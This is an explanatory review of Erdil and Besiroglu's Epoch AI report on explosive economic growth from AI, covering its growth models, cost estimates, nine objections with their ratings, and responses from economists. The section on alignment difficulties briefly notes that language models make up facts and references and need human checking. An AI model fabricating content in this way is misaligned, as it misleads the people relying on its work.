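# Erdil and Besiroglu's review of the arguments for explosive economic growth from AI

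## The question in 2023 and the three arguments for explosive growth

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* is a report by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in artificial intelligence. They published it in September 2023 and revised it in July 2024. They ask whether AI that can do most of the work people do would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. They put the odds of this happening by the end of the century at roughly even.

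Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year, is at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing GWP with its earlier peak excludes recoveries, such as 40% growth in the year after the world economy lost half its output. GWP now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it about every 23 years, while 30% annual growth would double it in less than three years.

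A few researchers had worked on the question before. Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), extended a standard growth model to include machines that can replace workers. He found that growth would rise from 4.3% to 45% a year if computer prices kept halving every two years. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), treated AI as the latest stage of two centuries of automation. They were more cautious, because tasks that remain essential and hard to improve can hold growth down even when machines do nearly everything else, which economists call a Baumol effect. Davidson, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), used the same 30% threshold. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and only a few hundred more to reach 3%, and Davidson judged a further rise to 30% by 2100 "plausible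 but far from certain".

Erdil and Besiroglu wanted to add estimates of how severe a bottleneck, or how slow automation, would have to be to keep growth under 30%. Their case for explosive growth starts from a difference between labor and other inputs. Machines and buildings are "accumulable" because an economy can get more of them by reinvesting part of its output, but a country does not get more workers just by becoming richer. *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's plain-language summary of the report, says labor is probably the only key input that an economy cannot readily scale up as it grows. AI that can replace workers would make labor accumulable too.

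### Increasing returns to scale

If an economy duplicated every factory, machine and worker, its output should roughly double, which economists call constant returns to scale. But any number of people can use the same idea at once, so the second set of factories can use the same designs as the first. An economy that doubles its physical inputs and also improves its designs therefore more than doubles its output, which means it has increasing returns. If all its inputs are accumulable, this creates a feedback loop in which extra output is invested in more inputs, which raise output more than proportionally.

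The report's model has two equations. One gives output:

Y = A · K^β

K is the stock of accumulable inputs. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantity of labor and capital does not explain, which economists read as the level of technology. The exponent β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%. The other equation describes research:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) · I^λ

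Here I is research effort, λ measures the gain from adding more of it at a given moment, and φ measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. The ratio r = λ/φ is the returns to research, the percentage rise in technology that eventually results from a sustained 1% rise in research effort.

Growth accelerates when r + β is greater than 1. To see why, suppose that output grows at a steady rate g and that fixed shares of it go to research and investment. Research effort and K then also grow at g. Technology grows at r·g, and output at r·g + β·g, which equals g only if r + β is exactly 1. If the sum is greater than 1, growth at any rate leads to faster growth. The growth rate then rises with output, and output in the equation reaches infinity in finite time, which is called hyperbolic growth. If the sum is less than 1, growth slows toward zero unless something outside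 the loop, such as a rising population, sustains it.

The value of r comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared the growth of American productivity with the growth of research effort. In the 2017 working paper of the same title, they calculated that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Their published central estimate for the whole economy implies an r of about 0.32.

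As long as the workers are human, only capital is accumulable, so β is about 0.3 and the sum is 0.62, which is too low for explosive growth. Once AI makes labor accumulable too, β rises to about 1 and the sum to 1.32. β only has to exceed 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, so growth would still accelerate even if doubling all the accumulable inputs raised output by little more than 60%.

The estimate of r is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalyzed the same American data. Dividing average productivity growth (1.41% a year) by the growth of research inputs (5.15%) gives 0.27, and their statistical fit gives about 0.25. They also could not rule out, at the usual level of significance, that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Bloom and his co-authors estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending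 by wages, and in their online appendix Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) tried two other wage series, which imply a higher r of about 0.4. Raising r from 0.25 to 0.4 lowers the threshold for β only from 0.75 to 0.60, and if β is 1, any positive r is enough. The argument therefore depends less on r than on whether doubling machines, buildings and AI workers would come close to doubling output when land and other fixed resources stay the same.

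The condition also does not determine how quickly growth accelerates. With β = 1, r = 0.32 and λ = 1, the formula in the report's appendix implies that the growth rate rises with roughly the 0.24 power of output, so an economy ten times larger grows only about 1.75 times as fast. An economy starting at 3% growth would take about 120 years to reach 30%. Explosive growth this century requires growth to jump soon after AI workers arrive, and the increasing-returns argument does not by itself imply such a jump.

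The equations are based on semi-endogenous growth theory. In this theory, growth comes from research, and because ideas get harder to find, growth depends on a growing number of researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu offer three pieces of historical evidence for it. First, when food and technology limited population, more output led to more people and so more ideas. Growth should therefore have accelerated, and judging by the long-run record, it did. Second, when population growth slowed in richer countries during the twentieth century, output growth should have stopped rising, and it did. Third, because people can multiply only so fast, long-run growth should have a ceiling of the same order as the fastest population growth, around 3% a year, which also fits the record.

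Erdil and Besiroglu call this moderately strong evidence. They concede that the figures for distant centuries are disputed and that some economists consider institutions a more fundamental cause of growth. All three tests also come from economies with human workers. The results support the feedback from output to ideas, but applying the theory to an economy where the added workers are computers is an extrapolation.

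### A growing stock of digital workers

Growth could reach 30% with no technical progress whatever, if AI workers were cheap enough to build in large numbers. For this argument Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology fixed and assume constant returns:

Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3

L is now the number of workers, human or digital, and K is all other capital. Society invests a share s of its output in AI workers, which cost c dollars each, and in other capital. Growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes to AI workers and 30% to other capital, matching the exponents on L and K. Both stocks then grow at the same rate as output, and the fixed number of humans soon becomes a negligible share of L.

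To put a number on A, the authors use the American economy of 2019: output of about $20 trillion, 180 million people at work and a capital stock of $70 trillion. Solving for A gives about 2,337. If machines and chips wear out slowly enough to ignore, the model reduces to one line:

growth per year ≈ 1262 · s · c^(−0.7)

Doubling the saving rate doubles growth. Halving the cost of an AI worker raises it by about 62%.

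Erdil and Besiroglu base their estimate of c on the human brain. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 study for the funder Open Philanthropy gave a best guess of 10^15 arithmetic operations per second for the brain's computation, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a dollar of AI hardware buys 2 × 10^18 operations a year, so a digital worker as efficient as a brain would cost about $15,000. At a saving rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country, growth would be 30%. Carlsmith's higher estimate of 10^16 operations per second raises the cost to $150,000 and cuts growth to about 6%. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at the hardware prices of the time.

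The hardware figure of 2 × 10^18 operations a year per dollar does not follow from the inputs in the report's footnote. The footnote assumes an H100, then the leading data-center chip, performing 4 × 10^15 operations a second at 40% utilization for three years, with a purchase price of $30,000 and an energy bill of another $30,000. By this reference's calculation, those inputs yield about 8.4 × 10^17 operations a year per dollar, less than half the report's figure. Leaving out the energy bill gives 1.7 × 10^18, which rounds to the report's figure, but the report defines c to include electricity. The first version has the same total but gives the chip's speed for half-precision arithmetic, while the 2024 revision gives it for 8-bit. At 8.4 × 10^17 operations a year per dollar, an AI worker costs about $36,000.

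| Cost of one AI worker | Basis | Growth at 20% saving | Saving rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | The report's central figure | 30% | 20% |
| $36,000 | Footnote inputs, energy included | 16% | 37% |
| $150,000 | The report's hardware price, high brain estimate | 6% | about 100% |

So the central case falls short of explosive growth at Western saving rates, though not at the highest rates seen in East Asia. Depreciation also makes explosive growth harder to reach. A chip that lasts three years loses about a third of its value each year, which is significant relative to growth of 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if everything depreciated at 30% a year, the saving rate would have to double to 40%.

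Erdil and Besiroglu also test what happens if investment takes time. They let actual investment I move gradually toward the amount society wants to invest, sY: dI/dt = η · (sY − I), where 1/η is the typical delay. If η equals the growth rate the economy would have without delays, growth falls to 0.618 of that rate, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. They regard this effect as small next to the other uncertainties. In their central case, though, this value of η means a delay of a little over three years and lowers growth from 30% to between 18% and 19%, below their threshold for explosive growth. Getting back to 30% would require twice the saving rate.

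Cheaper computation has the opposite effect. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips bought at the end of 2025 delivered about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as those of early 2023. Its November 2026 figures put the gain at 49% a year since 2023, enough to bring the recalculated $36,000 back to about $15,000.

Erdil and Besiroglu give other reasons to think that c could fall. A developer can train an AI system once and run any number of copies, which spreads the training cost and lets every copy be of the best system available. There is also little reason to think evolution found the most efficient way to turn computation into ability. Two omitted factors might raise c. A rush to buy chips would push up their price, and many jobs need a body. Erdil and Besiroglu cite industrial robots at about $100,000 each. Adding one to every $15,000 worker would lower growth to around 7%, although many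 jobs need no robot and mass production would make robots cheaper.

Another objection concerns the difference between having more people and having richer people. Doubling a population may double output while leaving each person no better off. AI workers do not consume in this model, so their output has to show up as higher consumption per human, which may be harder to expand without new kinds of goods. Erdil and Besiroglu give this objection some weight, especially if AI fails to speed up research. They respond that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its wealthiest residents would multiply output many times over without new technology.

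*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the wider literature, distinguishes the same two mechanisms. Automating production alone raises the growth rate dramatically, and automating research as well makes growth accelerate. Cheap digital workers would therefore provide the fast start that the increasing-returns argument lacks.

### A one-time jump from partial automation

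Even if AI never learns to do everything, output could still rise once by a large amount. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a lasting rise in the growth rate. If the rise is large and fast enough, growth exceeds 30% a year until the rise ends.

How big it is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Below 1 the tasks are complements, and whichever is scarce holds back the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu write ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative for complements, and model output as

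Y = A · (∫ I_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

where I_i is the input that goes to task i and the tasks run from 0 to 1. With a total input of I, the best plan before automation is to spread it evenly, which gives Y = A·I.

Now let AI take over every task except a share f, and let it supply unlimited input to the tasks it does. Since ρ is negative, I_i^ρ shrinks to zero for those tasks and they drop out of the sum. People move to the tasks that remain, each of which now receives I/f. Output becomes

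Y = A · (f · (I/f)^ρ)^(1/ρ) = A · I · f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

so automation multiplies it by f^((1−ρ)/ρ). With a tenth of tasks left to humans and ρ = −1, which means σ = 0.5, the factor is 100. Half of that, in the multiplicative sense, comes from crowding all the workers into a tenth of the tasks, which gives each task ten times the labor. The other factor of ten comes from plenty everywhere else.

A hundredfold rise requires growth of 58% a year if it takes ten years and 12% a year if it takes forty. For growth to average at least 30% a year, the rise must take no more than about seventeen and a half years.

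Erdil and Besiroglu take their range for σ from a 2020 review of studies of the US economy by Michael Knoblach and colleagues, who found values between 0.45 and 0.87, or ρ between about −1.2 and −0.14. But those studies measured substitution between capital and labor, while the model depends on substitution between tasks, which could well be harder. At ρ = −2, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider pessimistic, leaving a tenth of tasks to humans still allows a 32-fold rise. Leaving a quarter allows an eightfold rise, which would count as explosive only if it came within eight years.

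The weakest assumption here, as Erdil and Besiroglu stress, is that AI input is unlimited. If AI supplied only nine times the present input on each task, output could rise about tenfold at most, even with every task automated. In the example with f = 10% and ρ = −1, the hundredfold gain shrinks to about ninefold if automated tasks get nine times their old input, and to about 53-fold if they get a hundred times. Erdil and Besiroglu's brain-based estimate is that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could run perhaps 100 million digital workers, fewer than the American labor force of 165 million. They also know of no good evidence on f, and no reason within the model why it should be below 25%. The transition might also take decades.

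For these reasons, Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument least and advise against relying on it if the other two fail. If computation costs too much for digital workers to multiply quickly, it also costs too much to apply almost unlimited AI labor to the automated tasks.

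## The nine objections and the verdict of even odds

Erdil and Besiroglu rate each objection by how likely it is to keep growth below 30% a year even if AI can do most of the work people do. They use "about as likely as not" to mean a probability of 33–66%, "unlikely" 10–33%, "very unlikely" 1–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" less than 1%. They think five objections are unlikely to block explosive growth: regulation, slow automation, difficulties in controlling AI, shortages of land or energy, and flaws in economic statistics. Epoch AI names the first three of these as the strongest. They consider the other four objections very unlikely to block it: research getting harder, a preference for human-made goods, the record of past technologies, and physical limits.

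### Regulation

Governments could restrict large training runs, bar AI from courtrooms and hospitals unless a human supervises it, or interpret copyright law so that developers cannot use much of the data they need. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is a more plausible objection than it was a decade earlier, because the performance of AI now depends mainly on how much data and computation go into training. Training runs of more than about 10^27 arithmetic operations need so much hardware that governments could probably police them for some time.

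They expect this control to weaken as better software and cheaper chips lower the cost of training. The human brain shows how far the requirements could fall, since it reaches human-level ability with the energy and data of one lifetime. If AI came close to that, enforcing a ban would take surveillance on the scale of tracking every child born. Governments would also have strong reasons to allow AI, because it could multiply their output and give them a military advantage. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which is imperfect and has not stopped proliferation, rather than the tight regulation of nuclear power.

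Their historical example is Britain, which tried to keep Industrial Revolution technology to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers moved machines, blueprints and workers abroad from the 1780s until the 1840s, when Britain repealed the bans as futile. But British factories were free to use the machines throughout, so the episode is better evidence that technology spreads across borders despite bans than that governments cannot slow its use at home.

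Even temporary regulation could prevent explosive growth if it spread the gains over enough decades. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation may cause delay, but they see no compelling reason to expect it to hold growth near historical rates for several decades. A single large country that allowed full automation could make world output grow explosively once its own economy had outgrown the rest.

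### Slow automation

AI may automate some tasks decades before others. Automating physical work could require far more computation, data and research than automating office work, in which case the gains would arrive gradually. Even a 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years averages only 12% growth a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider an 80-year delay implausible. In the forecasts they draw on, full automation takes at most about ten billion times as much training computation as AI's first noticeable effect on the economy. They think that growing investment, cheaper hardware and better software would close this gap in 30 to 40 years at the slowest. Epoch AI is less sure, and lists the possibility that automation takes "a century or more" among the strongest arguments against explosive growth. Even 40 years may be too slow for explosive growth, because a hundredfold rise in output over that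 time averages 12% a year, and a 10,000-fold rise averages 26%.

Growth that averages below 30% could still count as explosive, because a single year of 30% growth meets the definition. Erdil and Besiroglu's second reply is that growth would be fastest when the last tasks are automated. When tasks are complements, the ones that people still do limit total output, so automating the last of them adds the most.

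Suppose the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5 and AI takes over 1% of tasks each year. Each automated task gets 100 times its former input, while the rest keep the same input. Output then takes about 50 years to double. Annual growth exceeds 30% only in the last three years, and automating the final 1% of tasks doubles output from 50 to 100 times its original level.

This reply assumes that automation continues at a steady pace to the end. If the last tasks are also the hardest, as the objection supposes, automation will slow when each task matters most. In the same example, growth never reaches 30% if people keep even 3% of the tasks.

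### Alignment difficulties

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. If it proves hard, companies may not want to deploy AI widely even where the law allows it. Language models that make up facts and references need a person to check their work. People who fear giving AI too much independence may also keep the important decisions for themselves, which would make human decision-making a bottleneck.

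In the model of partial automation, all of this raises f, the share of tasks left to humans. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that alignment difficulties could well block explosive growth if f is 25% and σ is 1/3. They consider both values unfavorable, but alignment makes them take an f of 25% more seriously. For several values of f, the table gives the total rise in output, assuming unlimited AI input to the automated tasks, and the longest time that rise can take if growth is to average 30%.

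| Tasks left to humans | Rise if σ ≈ 0.71 | Longest time | Rise if σ = 1/3 | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36,000-fold | 40 years | 89-fold | 17 years |
| 10% | 3,200-fold | 31 years | 32-fold | 13 years |
| 25% | 128-fold | 18 years | 8-fold | 8 years |

The result depends heavily on σ, whose value is uncertain. Epoch AI adds that developers would put great effort into alignment if alignment problems were holding back profits. That effort should eventually lower f, but Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the research could take a long time.

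Unlike regulation, this obstacle would not require governments to cooperate, because each company has its own reason to limit its use of AI if unreliable AI loses it money.

### Land, energy and other fixed inputs

An economy cannot accumulate land the way it can accumulate machines and AI workers. A severe shortage of land or energy could push β, the returns to accumulable inputs, below the 0.68 that accelerating growth requires.

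Erdil and Besiroglu first estimate the risk from history. Growth rates have risen by about one and a half orders of magnitude (roughly 30-fold) since the beginning of farming, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, the limit on population growth. To turn this into a probability they use a formula from Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has occurred. The chance of meeting another bottleneck before growth rises tenfold is

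1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40%

This figure is very rough because it rests on a single past bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu give a much lower probability after looking at particular inputs. Cities and other built-up land cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, so they could expand by a factor of 67. For energy, Erdil and Besiroglu compare sunlight of 4.4 × 10^16 watts with human use of 4 × 10^13 watts and find room for a thousandfold increase.

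Elsewhere Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people use 0.01% of the energy reaching the Earth, which implies room for a 10,000-fold increase. This estimate is more accurate than the other one, since the Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and people use about 2 × 10^13. The discrepancy matters little, because land would run short before energy if output per square kilometer stayed the same.

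Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that a hundredfold expansion permits explosive growth if full automation takes 20 years or less. However, a hundredfold expansion over 20 years averages 26% growth a year, and a 67-fold expansion averages 23%. In either case, growth could still exceed 30% in some years, and using land more efficiently would allow further growth.

A separate question is how quickly an economy can build factories and machines. China has sustained growth of around 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%, so explosive growth requires only doubling that peak, with help from AI. But China was catching up with richer countries and could buy their equipment and copy their methods, whereas the world as a whole has no richer economy to learn from.

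### Economic statistics

Explosive growth might not appear in official figures even if it occurs. Statistical agencies are slow to include new kinds of products, and they may measure too rarely to catch a short burst of growth. Output figures also leave out much of the benefit people get from free services such as Wikipedia and online search.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that early estimates of gross domestic product (GDP) in large rich economies do not differ systematically from later, more complete ones. This suggests that incomplete data does not bias the early estimates, but it does not test the methods used for both. If both estimates miss the value of a new product, comparing them will not reveal the error.

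Erdil and Besiroglu's evidence on free services is more direct. By one estimate they cite, including free content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5%. Other studies find larger effects, on the order of tenths of a percentage point.

Erdil and Besiroglu also expect statistical agencies to improve as the economy grows and good figures become more important. If measurement errors could go in either direction, they should make a forecaster less confident of any outcome, including slow growth. They think it exceptionally unlikely that mismeasurement would block explosive growth in any sense they care about, since the economy would have been transformed whether or not the change appeared in the statistics.

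### The four weaker objections

Research might become so difficult that extra researchers, human or digital, barely improve technology. But if doubling the other inputs comes close to doubling output, even small returns to research are enough for growth to accelerate. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu describes a study of the chess program Stockfish that compared the number of proposed improvements its developers tested with the computation that the successful ones saved. The returns to research on Stockfish were somewhat better than in the economy as a whole, which would help growth accelerate if software came to dominate research.

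Even if the returns to research were poor, a growing stock of digital workers could produce explosive growth, provided they were cheap enough.

People may also want other people to do certain jobs. Computers play better chess than any human, yet audiences still watch human tournaments, and many people may prefer a human teacher or therapist. Erdil and Besiroglu apply their formula for partial automation to this preference. They think people would insist on human work for 5–10% of present tasks. With σ at 0.7, the value they assume, output could rise by three to four orders of magnitude.

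Using their pessimistic values, f = 25% and σ = 1/3, Erdil and Besiroglu round the eightfold rise up to an order of magnitude and call it sufficient for explosive growth if it takes less than a decade. But an eightfold rise over ten years averages only 23% a year. They also say that, with these same values, alignment difficulties could plausibly block explosive growth. Their lower rating for human preferences therefore depends on their view that people would insist on human work for far fewer than a quarter of tasks.

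Erdil and Besiroglu add that AI systems might one day own property and buy things, without any preference for human work. They also point out that energy use, chip production and military strength could grow explosively even if human preferences held down GWP. Such growth may matter more than GWP, but it does not answer the objection, which is about GWP.

A simpler objection is that past technologies did not accelerate growth. Electricity, cars and computers changed daily life, but income per person in the United States kept growing at about 2% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that this record makes explosive growth improbable for most inventions, including fusion power. They treat AI as an exception because it could allow labor to be accumulated like capital. Their reply depends on growth models that predict explosive growth under that condition, and no earlier technology has tested this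 prediction.

The last objection is that physics limits what an economy can produce. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the laws of physics would allow about 10^40 computing operations a year on Earth, enough for 10^17 digital workers at 10^23 operations each, or about ten million times the human population. Even if every worker used as much energy as a person does now, there would be room for a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase. Growth of 30% a year would use up that room in 26 to 35 years, so these limits restrict how long explosive growth could last more than whether it could begin.

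### The verdict

If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them blocks explosive growth would be the product of their individual chances of failing. Based on the ratings, that product is between 9% and 57%, or about 24% if each objection is at the midpoint of its range.

Erdil and Besiroglu think the true figure is higher because the objections are correlated. If two objections each have a 20% chance of blocking explosive growth and are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. But if the first objection's failure raises the second's chance of failing from 80% to 90%, the chance that both fail is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

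They give two main reasons to expect such a correlation. The first is that if many AI systems can solve problems well enough to get around one bottleneck, they can probably get around others. The second is that several objections require σ to be low, so evidence that tasks substitute easily for one another would weaken all of them. If the objections overlapped completely, the chance that none succeeds would be the chance that the strongest one fails, which is 67–90% by their ratings. Their verdict, that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if such AI arrives, lies between the results for independent and completely overlapping objections.

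Erdil and Besiroglu call any probability of explosive growth below 20% unreasonably low. A figure that low requires most objections to be stronger than the midpoints of their own ratings and only weakly correlated. They also reject high confidence in explosive growth, partly because their models have never been tested on an economy in which machines can replace workers.

The correlation argument has gaps. More capable AI may be better at getting around shortages, but it could also frighten governments into stricter regulation. Rating objections one at a time can also miss cases where two of them together would prevent growth from accelerating, though neither would alone. Growth accelerates if the returns to research and the returns to accumulable inputs add up to more than 1. Lowering the first from 0.32 to 0.2 leaves the sum at 1.2, and lowering the second from 1 to 0.75 leaves it at 1.07.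 Doing both lowers it to 0.95, which is too low for growth to accelerate.

Erdil and Besiroglu also give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by the end of the century. This is a stronger claim than even odds of explosive growth if AI capable of such automation arrives, because that AI might not arrive. If both probabilities were exactly 50%, the AI would have to be certain to arrive this century. If the conditional probability were 66%, the top of the range for "about as likely as not", even odds overall would still require a 76% chance of arrival. Erdil and Besiroglu call its arrival plausible and refer to other forecasts without giving their own probability. Epoch AI puts the odds that advanced AI brings such growth this century at "perhaps slightly better than even".

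Erdil and Besiroglu leave several questions open, including how much capable robots will cost, whether governments have ever blocked a comparably valuable technology for long, and how much more superhuman intelligence would be worth than human-level intelligence. They say the answers could change their views considerably.

Erdil and Besiroglu kept the nine ratings and the verdict in their 2024 revision, but dropped an admission that the work was "perhaps not very balanced". They had written there that they searched harder for objections than for supporting arguments, and that the long list of objections might make explosive growth look less likely than they believed it was. They had added that they now found explosive growth highly plausible, probably more so than most economists did, and that this was partly why they dealt with some objections briefly.

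## How economists and commentators responded, 2023 to 2026

### The debate between Clancy and Besiroglu

In the spring of 2023, while Erdil and Besiroglu were preparing the report, Matt Clancy and Besiroglu debated its main question in *The Great Inflection?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Clancy was an economist at Open Philanthropy who studied innovation. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's growth rate, sustained for a decade or more. Clancy took this to mean income per person growing 20% a year, which would fit about 90 years of ordinary progress into ten. The report's threshold is higher, at 30%, but growth has to reach it for only one year.

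Besiroglu estimated a 65% chance of explosive growth once AI does the vast majority of human tasks, while Clancy estimated 10–20%. Besiroglu also thought AI matching human abilities was about 80% likely to arrive this century. The report gives no such figure, but multiplying Besiroglu's two estimates yields 52%, close to the report's overall conclusion of even odds.

Clancy's main argument adapts a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones. Inventing new technology takes an enormous number of tasks, from developing theories to working out how to manufacture a product, and inventors cannot skip any of them. If machines do half the tasks instantly, the other half still need as much work as before. Moving the displaced people to those tasks doubles the workforce on each, so invention goes twice as fast. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, but each task needs 1% more hours each year because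 ideas get harder to find, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thought this matched the twentieth century, when machines took over dock work, assembly and calculation without speeding up American growth. In this model, growth becomes explosive only if automation speeds up greatly or reaches every task.

Clancy did not work out how long a burst of automation would keep growth high. Suppose machines suddenly take over 90% of research tasks and automation then stops. Research goes ten times as fast and growth jumps from 2% to 20%, but researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. If research effort rising by 1% a year sustains 2% growth, as in Clancy's round numbers, growth falls to 10% after ten years. With the report's r of 0.32, growth falls to 10% in under two years and to less than 3% after ten. The more realistic value therefore strengthens Clancy's case, at least if AI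 automates research and nothing else.

Besiroglu replied that bottlenecks reduce the value of extra machine work but don't eliminate it. He estimated that if AI could do 75% of all tasks, the economy might need a tenfold increase in digital workers to match the effect of doubling the number of human workers. In the report's task model, a tenfold increase is more than enough to double output if σ is above about 0.34, even if nobody changes jobs. But if σ is below 1/3, no number of digital workers would double output unless people moved to the tasks that AI cannot do. Besiroglu concluded that Clancy's argument works only if at least a quarter of all tasks cannot be automated, or if automation takes about a century.

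Clancy asked why, by the same logic, growth had not already accelerated, since companies could always build more machines and rising wages gave them ever more reason to automate what people still did. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required costly changes around them, whereas one AI system could take on many tasks at once. Investors can also buy more computing power much faster than a country can train more engineers. He said that the computation used to train AI systems had doubled every six months for ten years, a 100-million-fold increase. (Doubling at that rate would give only about a millionfold increase.) Clancy noted that this growth in computation had not yet accelerated economic growth.

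Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI. Crops take time to grow, drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress, and many jobs leave no data for a machine to learn from, so an AI might have to learn them as slowly as an apprentice does. In contests such as politics, advertising and patent disputes, more intelligence on both sides may achieve little. Besiroglu replied that researchers could replace some experiments with simulations and run many others at once, for example by launching dozens of rocket designs together instead of one a year. He thought a scarce material would limit growth only if it were vital, hard to replace and so rare that even great efforts could not increase its supply tenfold.

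Clancy found these replies speculative. He also objected that Besiroglu expected powerful AI to overcome regulation, though AI would become that powerful only if it got past the other bottlenecks. He argued that no single bottleneck had to prevent explosive growth, because different ones would slow different industries. Industries without bottlenecks would shrink as a share of the economy as their products became cheap. This argument is hard to answer using the review's method of rating objections one at a time. Besiroglu ended by recommending a probability of explosive growth between 25% and 75%, which excludes Clancy's estimate.

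On July 11, 2023, two months before Erdil and Besiroglu's review appeared, the economist Dietrich Vollrath responded to the *Asterisk* debate in a post on *Economic Growth Blog* titled "Will AI cause explosive economic growth?" and subtitled "You don't even need to read this. The answer is No." Vollrath points out that people can use higher productivity either to produce more or to use fewer resources. If AI made farmland ten times as productive, a world that already grows enough food might farm a tenth of the land instead of growing ten times as much. This would hugely benefit the environment without increasing farm output.

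Vollrath has also argued that demand can hold growth down when people want several goods together. If they spend equally on two products, and productivity grows 50% a year in one and 10% in the other, average growth starts at 30%. As the first product gets cheaper, spending shifts to the second and the average falls toward 10%. This effect is weaker if AI improves almost everything at once, as the report assumes when it treats AI systems as workers who can take any job.

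### Responses to the published report

James Pethokoukis, in *Could AI really generate explosive economic growth?* (2023), welcomed the report in the month it came out. He noted that the growth economists John Fernald and Charles Jones had reached a similar result in 2014, when they wrote that growth rates could explode if capital replaced labor entirely. Pethokoukis wrote that most of the obstacles could be overcome individually, which does not answer Clancy's point about their combined effect.

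Samuel Hammond was far more critical in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). He expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time. He calls the report's result a "trivial consequence" of the AK model, a fragile model in which output is proportional to the stock of capital. Growth in that model stays steady only if the exponent on capital is exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge condition.

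However, only steady growth requires an exact value. The report's condition for accelerating growth is r + β > 1, and its central values add up to 1.32. Hammond's argument about r itself is better. He expects it to fall toward zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough, and he compares AI workers to migrant workers in Qatar, whose supply is so large that each additional one adds little. The comparison is imperfect, because in the report's models machines and buildings multiply along with the workers. But the report's estimate of r, 0.32, comes from an economy with human researchers, and if r fell to 0.1, β would have to exceed 0.9 for growth to accelerate.

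Even if r were zero, the argument from digital workers would still hold, because it assumes no technical progress. It does assume constant returns, so β has to be 1 for growth to stay steady, but growth changes slowly if β is close to 1. If β is 0.9 and growth starts at 30%, it is still about 24% after the stock of machines and AI workers has grown tenfold. A high cost per AI worker would weaken this argument more, and Hammond does not discuss it. The economist Philip Trammell raised a related concern on Epoch AI's podcast, Epoch After Hours, saying that discussions of explosive growth rely too heavily on one semi-endogenous model, developed by Charles Jones.

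Hammond also argues that increasing returns in one company or city do not add up to increasing returns for a whole economy. A pizzeria that sells more can invest in making pizza more efficiently, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help with those. The research he cites here mainly criticizes older growth models, which, unlike semi-endogenous theory, imply that a larger population permanently raises the growth rate. And since Bloom and his co-authors estimated r from the whole American economy, their figure already reflects any past losses from spreading research over more products.

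Hammond next asks who would consume the output. The comedian Jay Leno owns a large collection of cars but has only 24 hours a day to enjoy them. This limit matters more the longer explosive growth lasts. At a constant saving rate, consumption has to rise by 30% over one year of explosive growth and almost 14-fold over ten years.

Finally, Hammond doubts that institutions could survive explosive growth. He thinks it would involve massive violations of property rights and a change of regime. He considers China's rapid growth a poor precedent because it started from a much lower base, and compares this to a person in a car, who can survive accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds but not from 60 to 600. He does not estimate what pace would be too fast, but his concern that institutions would break down differs from the report's objection about regulation, in which governments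 choose to restrict AI.

Will Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, drew on Clancy and Hammond. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, he predicted that general human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime but that businesses would take decades to reorganize around it. Electricity took about 50 years to replace steam power, and automatic telephone switchboards took nearly a century to replace hand-operated ones.

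Rinehart overstates the case when he says explosive growth requires "frictionless adoption". In the report's model of partial automation, a hundredfold rise in output can take about seventeen years and still be explosive. But if AI spread as slowly as electricity, growth over the same rise would average less than 10% a year, so his examples support the slow-automation objection.

Growth may also slow without AI, so it isn't safe to assume that the steady 2% growth of the past century will continue. *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion*, an article on the OECD's AI website, cites a calculation that world growth would fall to zero within 85 to 250 years if population shrank by 1% a year.

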